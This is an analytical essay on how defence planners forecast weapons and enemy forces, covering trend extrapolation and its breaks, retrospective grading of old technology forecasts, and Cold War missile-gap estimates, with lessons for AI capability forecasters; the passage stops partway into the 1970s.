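# When trend extrapolation fails in defence forecasting, and what AI forecasters can learn

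## How defence planners forecast and what a trend break is

Defence forecasting means estimating, years or decades ahead, which weapons will exist, what forces an opponent will have and what kind of war a country may have to fight. Armed forces have to forecast because they buy equipment slowly. Alexander Kott (2019), then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, pointed out in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* that a major American weapon commonly takes about two decades to get from concept to first service, after ten or more years of underlying scientific research. An engineer who decides the layout of a tank today therefore has to guess which enemies it will face in the 2040s.

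Wrong forecasts can leave soldiers with unsuitable equipment. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) gives the example of American armoured vehicles that were designed for a war against the Soviet Union but used in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Abrams tank needed more fuel than the local infrastructure could easily supply, and roadside bombs were a serious danger to the tanks and an even greater one to the personnel carriers. These problems arose even though US law at the time required the Defense Department to write a 20-year forecast every four years.

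People who forecast the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) work in much the same way. They run successive AI models through a fixed set of tests, or measure how long a task each model can complete, in human working time, and plot the results against the models' release dates. Then they fit a curve and extend it to the date when a model should reach an important level of ability, such as being able to do a researcher's job. Some also poll experts or write scenarios. But their data go back only a few years, and many of the dates they have forecast are still in the future. Defence planners have made such forecasts since 1945, and enough of their target dates have passed for historians and statisticians to see where the methods went wrong.

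### Eighty years of official forecasts

In September 1944 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, met the aerodynamicist Theodore von Karman in a parked car at La Guardia Field in New York. Arnold expected to win the war and to lose his scientists to civilian life soon afterwards. He asked von Karman to gather eminent colleagues and report on what air war might look like decades ahead. *Prophecy Fulfilled* (Gorn, 1994), an official Air Force history, describes the group's visits to captured German laboratories and to Moscow. Von Karman delivered the summary volume of the report, *Toward New Horizons*, on 15 December 1945. The whole report comprised 32 monographs by 25 authors. It forecast that aircraft would fly far faster than sound and that pilotless craft would carry explosives several thousand miles.

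The Air Force repeated the exercise roughly once a decade, with a different kind of forecaster each time. Gorn (1988), in *Harnessing the Genie*, describes how independent scientists steadily lost influence over the next four studies. More than 300 people took part in the second, at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in the summers of 1957 and 1958. Gorn judges that it had no influence because its balanced survey of new technologies offered nothing to officials desperate to respond to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched in October 1957. By the fifth, in 1986, every participant was an Air Force employee, and the staff rejected 90% of the 1,100 outside ideas without formally reviewing them. Further studies followed in 1995 and in 2010, when the Air Force published *Technology Horizons*.

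Much of the method came from Project RAND, which started just after the Second World War inside the Douglas Aircraft Company to connect military planning with research. By RAND's account, it became an independent non-profit in May 1948, with the Air Force as its only client. Its staff developed the expert panels and scenario work described below, which RAND dates to the late 1950s and 1960s.

Britain now routinely publishes long-range official forecasts. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), the seventh edition of a series that began in 2003, looks out to 2055 on the stated premise that predicting the future is impossible. The ministry's *Future Operating Environments 2040*, published in March 2026, covers the conditions British forces might have to fight in. American intelligence has moved away from long-range forecasts. In August 2025 the Office of the Director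 of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced the end of the Strategic Futures Group, whose main job was to report on global trends every four years. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with the coming year. The US Army still runs several futures programmes, but the National Academies' *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026) found no substantive evidence that the Army had connected them to its research.

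### Panels, scenarios and red teams

Von Karman gathered eminent people and pooled their judgement. RAND's researchers distrusted face-to-face discussion among such people, because the loudest person can prevail over a better argument and people dislike dropping a stated opinion in front of colleagues. The researchers also tried combining the picks of horse-racing tipsters, whose forecasts anyone could check within a day. They arrived at the Delphi panel, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

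Theodore Gordon, co-author of the 1964 RAND panel study, explains the steps in *The Delphi Method* with a made-up question: when will people land on Mars? The organisers recruit experts in the relevant fields, usually 15 to 35 of them, and promise not to reveal who said what. In the first round, each expert names a date. In the second, everyone sees the range, and the organisers ask those with the earliest and latest dates to reconsider or give their reasons. One expert might expect a very late landing because robots can do all the work. In the third round, the organisers circulate that reason anonymously with the new group estimate, and anyone may respond, for example by arguing that only people could build the habitats. In the fourth, the organisers present the arguments again and collect final dates. The group's forecast is normally the median of those dates.

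Groups usually converge over the rounds, but the answer they agree on may be wrong. Gordon warns that one panel's result does not predict what a different panel would answer. Some researchers also object that the push for consensus hides useful dissent, according to the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*.

Scenario planning means preparing plans for several possible futures instead of relying on one. Herman Kahn, who pioneered it at RAND while studying nuclear deterrence, often started with a future free of surprises and then considered departures from it, though he knew that a surprise-free future was unlikely. Planners today first choose a question and a time horizon, then list whatever might shape the answer. For 2055, the British ministry lists six broad drivers, including climate change and great-power competition, with 22 trends under them. In Paul Schoemaker's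 account of the method, which the National Academies follow, planners then separate what they believe they know and can project forward from what they regard as uncertain or unknowable. The ministry's analysts score each trend for its likely impact and its uncertainty, and map which trends affect which others.

The planners then write a handful of futures that differ on points that are both important and uncertain; the UK Ministry of Defence published five. They test proposed plans against each future, looking for a plan that does tolerably in all of them. Finally, they may "backcast", working back from one of the futures to the present to find signposts, early events that would show the world heading that way. Danzig calls the aim foresight, meaning a grasp of the main variables and the range of alternatives rather than a prediction of one particular outcome. A scenario usually carries no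 probability, so nobody can score it right or wrong the way they can a dated forecast. Wargames are often discussed alongside scenarios, but a wargame explores how forces might behave inside a given scenario and does not estimate how likely that scenario is.

A red team is a group assigned to argue against a plan or estimate, or to play the opponent. The decision-maker picks people who had no part in the drafting and gives them the same evidence the drafters had. The team lists the stated and unstated assumptions, identifies those that would overturn the conclusion if they were wrong, and builds the strongest alternative account it can. When playing the opponent, it chooses moves that fit the opponent's aims and resources, and the planners must respond. The team should report directly to the decision-maker because the drafters have a motive to suppress its findings. In AI, "red-teaming" instead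 means attacking a model to find its flaws.

### A worked extrapolation and how it breaks

Trend extrapolation is forecasting a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and extending the curve. The forecaster chooses a measurable quantity, often a proxy for something that can't be measured directly. Many performance measures grow exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. For these, the useful number is the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double.

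Take some invented figures. The longest range of any anti-ship missile in service is 100 km in 1980, 150 km in 1984, 190 km in 1988, 290 km in 1992 and 400 km in 1996. On ordinary graph paper these points curve upwards and are awkward to extend by eye. A logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so that a rise of 1 in the logarithm means that the range has doubled. The five logarithms are 6.64, 7.23, 7.57, 8.18 and 8.64, and they lie close to a straight line. The usual least-squares fit gives

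log₂(range) = 7.65 + 0.124 × (year − 1988).

The line rises by 0.124 doublings a year, so one doubling takes 1 ÷ 0.124, or about eight years. The sixteen years from 1996 to 2012 contain two doublings, so the forecast for 2012 is four times 400 km, or about 1,600 km. The fit also looks good, with no point more than 6% off the line.

A trend break is a departure from a past trend larger than its earlier scatter would lead one to expect. It can take the form of a jump, a change of slope or a plateau. Suppose first that in 2000 a new engine doubles the range at a stroke, after which the old pace resumes. Or suppose that from 1996 money gets tight and the doubling time stretches to sixteen years. Or a treaty caps the range at 500 km, a figure the old trend would have reached in 1998. With the doubling time rounded to eight years, the results are these:

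| What happens after 1996 | Range in 2012 | Range in 2028 | Year the range reaches 1,600 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues (the forecast) | 1,600 km | 6,400 km | 2012 |
| Jump in 2000 | 3,200 km | 12,800 km | 2004 |
| Change of slope in 1996 | 800 km | 1,600 km | 2028 |
| Plateau from 1998 | 500 km | 500 km | never |

After the jump, the forecast stays too low by a factor of two, so a navy that planned to face 1,600 km missiles in 2012 faces them eight years early. The change of slope is harder to notice. By 1997 the true range is only about 4% below the forecast, which is within the old scatter, but the forecast is double the true range by 2012 and four times by 2028. The plateau causes the largest error in the long run, because the forecast keeps doubling while the range stays constant.

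The five points up to 1996 are the same in every row of the table, so a forecaster cannot tell from the line's fit, however close, which row will follow. To judge that, the forecaster has to ask about the driver, which is whatever keeps the trend going, such as money, physics or a government's decision. The National Academies likewise note that extending a historical trend may no longer give a meaningful forecast if the forces behind it change substantially.

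Real changes in a trend's slope can be very large. Kott compared weapons from the bow to the modern tank, covering 1300 to 2015, using a measure based mainly on the energy each could direct at a target per unit of time and per unit of the weapon's mass. That measure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. Kott attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the political revolutions around it. A forecaster in 1830 who extended the old trend to 1890 would have expected one doubling instead of four, and so predicted about an eighth of the actual value.

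### S-curves

Plateaus are the normal fate of any single technology. Engineers improve it slowly while they are still learning how it works, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears some limit, and the plot of its performance over time looks like a stretched letter S. A common formula for the shape is the logistic curve,

performance = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and m is the date at which performance reaches half the ceiling. Well before m this is almost exactly exponential growth. A forecaster with only early data will see a beautiful straight line on a logarithmic plot and can learn next to nothing from it about where the ceiling lies. Forecasters do fit growth curves of this kind to estimate when a product is nearing maturity, but the estimate is only much use once the bend has begun to show.

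A trend can run for a century because a new technology starts its own S-curve as the old one flattens, and the joined curves make a fairly smooth line. Kott's example is the computing speed that $1,000 would buy from 1900 to the early 2000s, which rose steadily while the machines changed from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes to transistors. Kott draws the odd but sensible conclusion that disruptions keep the long trend stable, and that the line would flatten without them.

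So it matters a great deal which quantity a forecaster extrapolates. The performance of one kind of device will flatten sooner or later. A broader measure, such as computations per dollar, may keep its pace, but extending it assumes that successors, perhaps not yet invented, will arrive in time. They can arrive late. On Kott's reading, smoothbore firearms had reached their plateau by the mid-1600s. Gunsmiths had been making rifles since the mid-1500s, but rifle performance did not begin to rise rapidly until the mid-1800s, about two hundred years after the musket had stopped improving. Some of the smoothness of a broad trend may also come from the choice of measure, since Kott's weapons formula is empirical and there is a fair amount of scatter around it.

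## Old technology forecasts graded against events

To find out how often forecasters are right, researchers must score a whole set of dated forecasts by one rule, not just collect the ones that now look foolish or brilliant. Few have done this for forecasts that look decades ahead.

### Forecasts of the 2020 battlefield

The main attempt to grade old technology forecasts in defence is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Philip Perconti, who was then director of the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020, and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, the papers of an Army study project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. They left out purely naval and air technologies, nuclear, chemical and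 biological weapons, and anything too vague to check. They also cut the caveats, so a forecast that something might exist if certain research went well became a statement that it would exist by 2020. This left 81 statements, for example that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions and that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout.

Ten senior civilian scientists working for the US Army scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with partial credit at about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each judge scored only statements in what they considered their own fields. Every statement got at least four scores, and the judges gave 637 scores in total. For a statement to count as entirely true, the technology had to exist somewhere in the developed world as a system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in at least experimental use, but no army had to have adopted it.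 Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing score, giving extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

The average score was 0.76. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as true, 66 of the 81 statements (81%) came true. Kott and Perconti then reviewed the list themselves and judged that 72 statements (89%) had at least pointed to a line of research that had made significant progress and still attracted investment. Kott and Perconti (2025) reported the same finding to NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, giving the accuracy as 76% or better.

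Statements about information technologies (sensing, command and control, cyber and electronic warfare) were much more accurate than those about physical technologies such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaging 0.87 against 0.65. Statements about weapons for hitting targets in plain view scored lowest, at 0.50. Kott and Perconti calculated that chance alone would produce so wide a gap between information and physical technologies less than 4% of the time. But that calculation treats the 81 statements as independent, and at least a dozen of them mention drones, so many would have failed together if drones had disappointed.

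### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What?" for one that baffled them. About 45% were accurate, meaning that their average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best mark. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers. Among the worst were human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives and inexpensive ground-based missile defence.

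As in the Army data, forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes this to trends towards cheaper and more capable computing and communications that were already visible in 1967 and then continued. Kott and Perconti think the reasons for the gap in the Army data are far from obvious. It may also be easier to get a sensor or a piece of software through its tests than a new kind of tank, which would favour information technologies under a rule that requires only a tested system.

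Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that for each of the 100 innovations someone responsible could argue "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, points out that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations. They called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. Each innovation on the first list should therefore have been more than 83% likely, but under half of them happened. The forecasts were poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities did not match how often the events occurred. Muehlhauser grants that the book is ambiguous, since Kahn and Wiener also disclaimed any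 attempt to predict.

### Scoring the date as well

Kott and Perconti's judges asked whether a technology existed by the deadline and ignored how early it had arrived. In a project for the Pentagon, reported in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) used a stricter test. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010, for example, had to come true between 2004 and 2016. About 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of those looking further ahead did.

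Carie Mullins, a co-author of that work, extended it twice. The first extension, in 2012, checked 1,055 forecasts for the Pentagon, and numerical trends again did better than opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The second, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), checked 435 forecasts on subjects from technology to population, all looking at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy commissioned it and chose the source documents. Only 152 (35%) passed. Trend extrapolation passed 48% of the time, scenarios 30% and expert opinion 16%.

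Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's set of longer-range forecasts, trend extrapolation did better than experts on both. In the statistical sample, 52 of 78 trend forecasts eventually came true, compared with 19 of 58 expert forecasts. When the event happened, trend forecasts missed its date by an average of 5.4 years and expert forecasts by ten.

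That is evidence for extending a trend rather than asking experts, but the comparison is not a fair one. All but one of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND panel, which had to guess at inventions, while half of the trend forecasts came from a single United Nations report on urban and rural population. Population is easier to project because many of the people are already alive. Results also varied widely between documents that used the same method. In a NASA study, 68% of the trend forecasts passed, compared with 20% in a UN outlook for agriculture.

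| Study | Forecasts | A forecast counts as right if | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology in 2020 | a tested, marketed or trial system exists by 2020 | 76% (average score) |
| Albright | 100 on technology by 2000 | the judges' average rating is "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | technology, 11 or more years ahead | the event falls within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
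| Mullins | 435 on many subjects, 10 or more years ahead | the event falls within 30% of the forecast's length, or in the range given | 35% |

Much of the spread in the last column probably comes from the scoring rules. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a forecast can count as correct if the technology arrived at any time before 2020, even if it already existed when the forecaster wrote. One statement they scored was that satellites and aircraft like JSTARS, an American radar plane, would track enemy forces, which JSTARS planes had already done in the 1991 Gulf War.

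### Vague wording and friendly judges

Vague forecasts are often easier to score as true. One of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list was "multiple applications" for lasers, followed by a long string of possible uses, which seems hard to get wrong. The specific forecast of hibernation for months at a time failed, but another specific forecast, direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, was also among the top four. Vagueness more reliably leads judges to disagree. Muehlhauser notes that Albright's panel disagreed most about items such as new techniques for keeping fit.

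A vague forecast can be almost impossible to score when the date matters. The 1964 RAND panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed they must have misunderstood the forecast. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites another 1964 forecast, of a central data store with "wide access" by 1991. As the internet grew, that forecast came true in quite different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

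Kott and Perconti removed the vaguest statements, which helps, but they also cut the caveats, so a writer who thought a weapon had a 40% chance of appearing gets the same mark as one who was sure of it. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the forecasters knew which of their forecasts to trust, which a planner needs to know when deciding where to spend money.

The ten Army scientists who judged the forecasts may also have been generous. They had spent 20 to 30 years developing and managing technology, and each chose which statements to grade. Nobody outside the Army seems to have graded the same list, so the size of any bias is unknown. The 89% deserves much less weight than the 76%, because Kott and Perconti estimated it by their own inspection while leading a laboratory that does such research. A line of research can also be funded for decades without producing a usable weapon.

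O'Hanlon graded his own forecasts fairly strictly. In the 1990s many American strategists believed a revolution in military affairs was under way. They often cited the steady doubling of computing power and assumed that rockets and vehicles would start to improve at a similar pace. O'Hanlon doubted it, and for his 2000 book he assessed 29 technologies one at a time, using basic physics, the engineering literature and conversations with weapons scientists to rate the progress he expected by 2020. "Moderate" meant an improvement of at most a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant perhaps 50–100%, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do important things they previously could not attempt. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) kept 19 of the ratings and changed ten, including all eight of the "high" ratings. Seven of those eight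 technologies had made only moderate progress, while progress in robotics had been revolutionary.

Even so, his scale allows lenient grading. He reports that the best infrared detectors had up to 100 times as many pixels as 20 years before, yet he kept his "moderate" rating for that category, partly because infrared sensors still cannot see through water or metal. Another judge could reasonably have marked that forecast wrong.

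### What a naive forecaster would have scored

A score of 76% means little unless we know what a forecaster with no special insight would have scored. O'Hanlon's list allows a rough check. By his revised ratings, 24 of the 29 technologies made moderate progress, so a forecaster who predicted "moderate" for all of them would have been right 24 times. O'Hanlon was right 19 times, but his forecast was more useful because he correctly rated computer hardware and software as revolutionary, and they made much of the progress in robotics possible.

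No such check exists for Kott and Perconti's 81 statements. All but five say that something will appear or improve, so they barely test whether the forecasters could tell which technologies would arrive. Since major weapons take about two decades to develop, someone who copied out the Army's research plans in 1995 might have done quite well. The list also contains contradictions. One statement predicts that aircraft will shoot each other down with lasers by 2020, and another says that there will be no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, so a planner reading both in 2000 would not have known which to believe.

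Mullins constructed a baseline in which a guesser picks a random date up to 36 years ahead, while the event can fall anywhere in a 59-year span. Such a guesser would pass the 30% test 21% of the time. Mullins concludes that every method beats this, but the statistical test checked only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing. Expert opinion scored 17% in the sample used for the test, which is below the guesser, and "passed" because the shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Muehlhauser does not find the random-guess model convincing. He would rather compare forecasts with a poll of educated people taken at the same time, or with a straight-line extension of the earlier data. For most old forecasts nobody recorded such a poll, and a straight-line extension requires a series of measurements that often does not exist.

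### Developments that nobody forecast

All of these scores leave out the technologies that arrived without a forecast. O'Hanlon thinks the most consequential military development of the period may have been the vulnerability of computerised forces to cyberattack. He did not adequately anticipate it, but it is not one of his 29 categories, so it does not lower his score. He says he underrated robotics because he looked at technologies one by one and so missed what would happen when small, cheap computers went into everything else. He adds that he could not have known that the wars after September 2001 would give the American military such strong reasons to arm drones.

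Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee. They call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, and say that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one. The omission matters for trend breaks because a forecaster can be right about most of a list and still miss the one change that upsets the plan. A researcher could measure these misses by listing the systems that mattered most in 2020 and then searching the 1990s literature for anyone who had described them.

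Still, Kott makes a good case for this sort of forecasting with the Future Combat Systems programme, the Army's attempt to build a family of light, networked vehicles, which it cancelled in 2009. He argues that the Army should have seen in the 1990s that the technology was decades away. O'Hanlon's work suggests that it could have. O'Hanlon saw nothing in the trends in engines and armour that would let light vehicles replace the Abrams tank, and in 2018 he found that both had improved only moderately. He relied largely on published research and some basic physics. A forecast can be useful for such a decision even if nobody can say precisely how much better than chance the forecaster is.

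Kott wants armed forces to forecast continuously, using historical data and documented methods, and to learn from their mistakes. That would answer many of the objections to the archives of old forecasts if forecasters recorded a probability, a date and a simple baseline forecast each time, and somebody later checked the forecasts against events. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind the most prominent long-range studies, or their funders, had ever made such a check.

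## Forecasts of Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces checked against later counts

Forecasts of an opponent's nuclear forces are easier to grade than lists of inventions, because they usually give a number and a date. During the Cold War, American officials forecast how many bombers, missiles and warheads the Soviet Union would have, and satellites and Soviet archives later showed the actual numbers. The officials expected far too many missiles in the late 1950s, too few in the 1960s and too many warheads around 1980.

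### The missile gap

In the mid-1950s, American officials thought the Soviet Union was building a large force of long-range bombers. Better intelligence disproved this "bomber gap", but by then the Soviet Union was putting its main effort into missiles, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and documents.

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. It launched Sputnik on 4 October. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States. The intelligence agencies encouraged this belief through their National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed written judgements of all the US agencies. In December 1957 they wrote that the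 Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls this the greatest overestimate of the period. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA's figure for 1960 was 100 in late 1957, and the Air Force's was 500.

The agencies lowered their figures over the next two years. Their most important forecast was the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), which the board formally approved in February 1960. It was the first to concentrate on missiles on launchers rather than on missiles built, since a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat. Air Force intelligence dissented and gave its own figures. Bird and Bird's collection includes the launcher numbers that analysts established afterwards:

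| Date | Launchers later counted | Air Force forecast | Agreed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The Arms Control Association counts only two deployed Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960, but the difference between counts is small compared with the error in a forecast of 35.

The estimators had no launchers to count outside the Soviet test range, so they could not fit a curve to past numbers and looked first at the pace of testing. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959. By August 1959 the Soviet Union had made only 15, and the panel concluded that the programme was deliberate rather than a crash effort. The estimators then based the low end of their forecast on the output of one missile factory and the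 high end on the output of two.

The estimators also tried to work out how many missiles Soviet planners would want. They calculated that 400–500 on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviet Union a very good chance of severely damaging the bases of America's nuclear bombers. Only a crash programme could produce that many in time, and they saw no sign of one. They concluded that the Soviet leaders wanted a smaller force that could still deter an attack or strike first.

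Each step was reasonable, yet the forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The CIA later concluded that sometime in 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The first model was unwieldy and needed a great deal of ground equipment. Soviet engineers kept test-firing it, and the estimators took this as their best evidence that deployment would follow, although testing was no longer a good proxy for deployment.

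### What the Soviet Union could build and what it probably would

Until January 1960 the Defense Department told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, rather than how many it was likely to deploy. Politicians and newspapers then compared this figure with the number of missiles the United States planned to deploy. The comparison was misleading because it set an upper limit against a best guess. Two countries with identical factories and plans would each have seen a gap in the other's favour.

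In 1959 Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability", while the new ones were estimates of what the Soviet Union would probably do. He said there was no missile gap on this basis. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. CIA director Allen Dulles answered that the new forecast also drew on better evidence about the Soviet programme.

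Gates was right to separate the two numbers, because a planner needs the possible number to judge how bad things could get and the probable number to decide what to prepare for first. But the change did not make the forecasts accurate, since 140–200 missiles by mid-1961 was the probable number. Analysts need to know about a country's factories to estimate what it can build, but to estimate what it will build they also need to know what its leaders want, and the agencies knew very little about that. Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, accepted that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme, but he still forecast 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964 because he believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority". The other agencies thought a substantial deterrent would satisfy them.

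### Secrecy and the interests of the forecasters

Soviet secrecy left room for all these opinions. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, chairman of the board that drafted the estimates, wrote that the agencies had firm evidence on how Soviet ICBMs performed but only fragmentary evidence on how many there were. He would have preferred to give no numbers, but the missile was too great a threat for the agencies to leave them out.

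In early 1960 a working group examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have been building launch sites. It confirmed only the test range, classed none of the others as probable, four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and doubted or rejected the rest. CIA analysts also estimated from American experience that a force of about 500 ICBMs would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they found no trace of such an effort. But the estimators had decided that the lack of firm evidence did not rule out deployment. Air Force analysts insisted that the missiles could be in areas that no spy plane had photographed, as Day recounts in *Of myths and missiles*. Nobody could disprove this without photographing nearly the whole country.

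The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the problem worse by bluffing. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and the claim was treated as fact in a CIA paper that June. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights. By September 1961 satellite photographs had led the agencies to cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers, which was still somewhat too high.

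The American armed services also had money at stake. Air Force analysts, whose service stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, produced the highest missile figures. In the estimate for 1960 they expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50 and the CIA came in between. The services also disagreed about heavy bombers. The forecast approved in February 1960 gave an agreed figure of 120 for mid-1964, but the Air Force expected 200 and the Army 75. It is hard to prove that anyone skewed a number on purpose, and Walsh may have sincerely believed in a Soviet drive for superiority. Self-interest can explain only the differences between the services, because the Army and Navy had no reason to exaggerate the need for Air Force missiles and their figure of 50 was still about twelve times too high.

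The agencies were also looking mainly at missiles that could reach the United States. Wohlstetter points out in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* that they greatly underestimated how many shorter-range missiles the Soviet Union would aim at Europe. By 1963 that error roughly cancelled out the overestimate of ICBMs.

### Too few missiles in the 1960s

After the missile gap, many American scientists and commentators concluded that the United States always overestimates its opponent. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, tested this idea in a 1974 article. He collected every long-range prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972. He left out short-term predictions that mostly covered missile launchers already under construction. He then compared the 51 long-range predictions, each with a low and a high figure,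 with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the forecast date.

In 49 of the 51 cases the Soviet force exceeded the middle of the predicted range, and in 42 it exceeded even the high figure. The low figure was never too high. Wohlstetter also calculated how large the predictions were on average, using the middle of each range:

| Soviet force | Predictions | Predicted total as a share of the actual total | Predicted increase as a share of the actual increase |
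|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | not given |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | not given |

The last column is the better test of forecasting, because it leaves out launchers the Americans already knew about when they made the prediction. The Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBMs as predicted and about twice as many submarine-launched missiles. The officials also repeatedly expected the Soviet Union to retire its bombers, but it kept most of them.

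These 51 results are weaker evidence than 51 independent forecasts would be. They cover four kinds of weapon in one country over one decade, and many are predictions of the same build-up made a year apart, so a single misjudgment of Soviet intentions would have produced dozens of errors. The series starts in 1962, just after the missile gap, so it cannot show how often American officials overestimated Soviet forces over the whole Cold War, though it does refute the claim that they always did.

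Wohlstetter traces the underestimates to a theory, held by many American strategists, that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack because they could destroy an enemy's main cities. The strategists assumed that Soviet planners agreed. In 1964–65 the Soviet Union had roughly 200 ICBMs, and Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, said he saw no sign that it wanted a force as large as America's. Two years later the Soviet Union had 570. Early in 1968 the Defense Department reported that the number had more than doubled in a year, from 340 to 720, and predicted that growth would slow. Its prediction for 1972 was far too low.

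Extending the trend would not have worked either. A forecaster in October 1967 who assumed the Soviet Union would keep adding 380 ICBMs a year would have expected about 2,500 by mid-1972. The Soviet Union had about 1,300 that year, not counting older models, according to Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*. McNamara's department was right that the growth would slow, but expected this too soon.

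The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* found that the agencies had underestimated the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated it in the 1950s. The 1960s error was a far smaller percentage of the Soviet force, which was much larger by then. Forecasts for the next year or two were better than those for several years ahead. According to the CIA, the estimates were too low because the estimators did not realise how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. Khrushchev had paid for missiles by cutting conventional forces. The leaders who overthrew him in 1964 expanded both, at a cost that eventually helped to ruin the Soviet economy.

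The estimators probably also overcorrected. According to Wohlstetter, American analysts had expected the first Soviet ICBM test to come later than it did, and the overestimates after Sputnik were a reaction to that mistake. The embarrassment of the missile gap then pushed officials toward underestimates. If this account is right, forecasters who have just made a public mistake may be particularly likely to make the opposite one. This effect is hard to separate from that of the strategists' theory about 200 missiles, which would have led officials to expect a small Soviet force even without the missile gap.

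The 1960s forecasts are also evidence against the idea that officials forecast whatever suits their budget. The Defense Department had the same interest in a large Soviet threat as before, yet it underestimated that threat for ten years. Wohlstetter found that many outsiders dismissed its true reports of the Soviet build-up as the usual scare tactics.

### The window of vulnerability

By the 1970s American analysts could count Soviet ICBMs fairly reliably by satellite. They now argued about what the missiles could do and how many warheads they would carry in ten years. From 1974 the Soviet Union deployed ICBMs with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and it was soon adding about 500 warheads a year.

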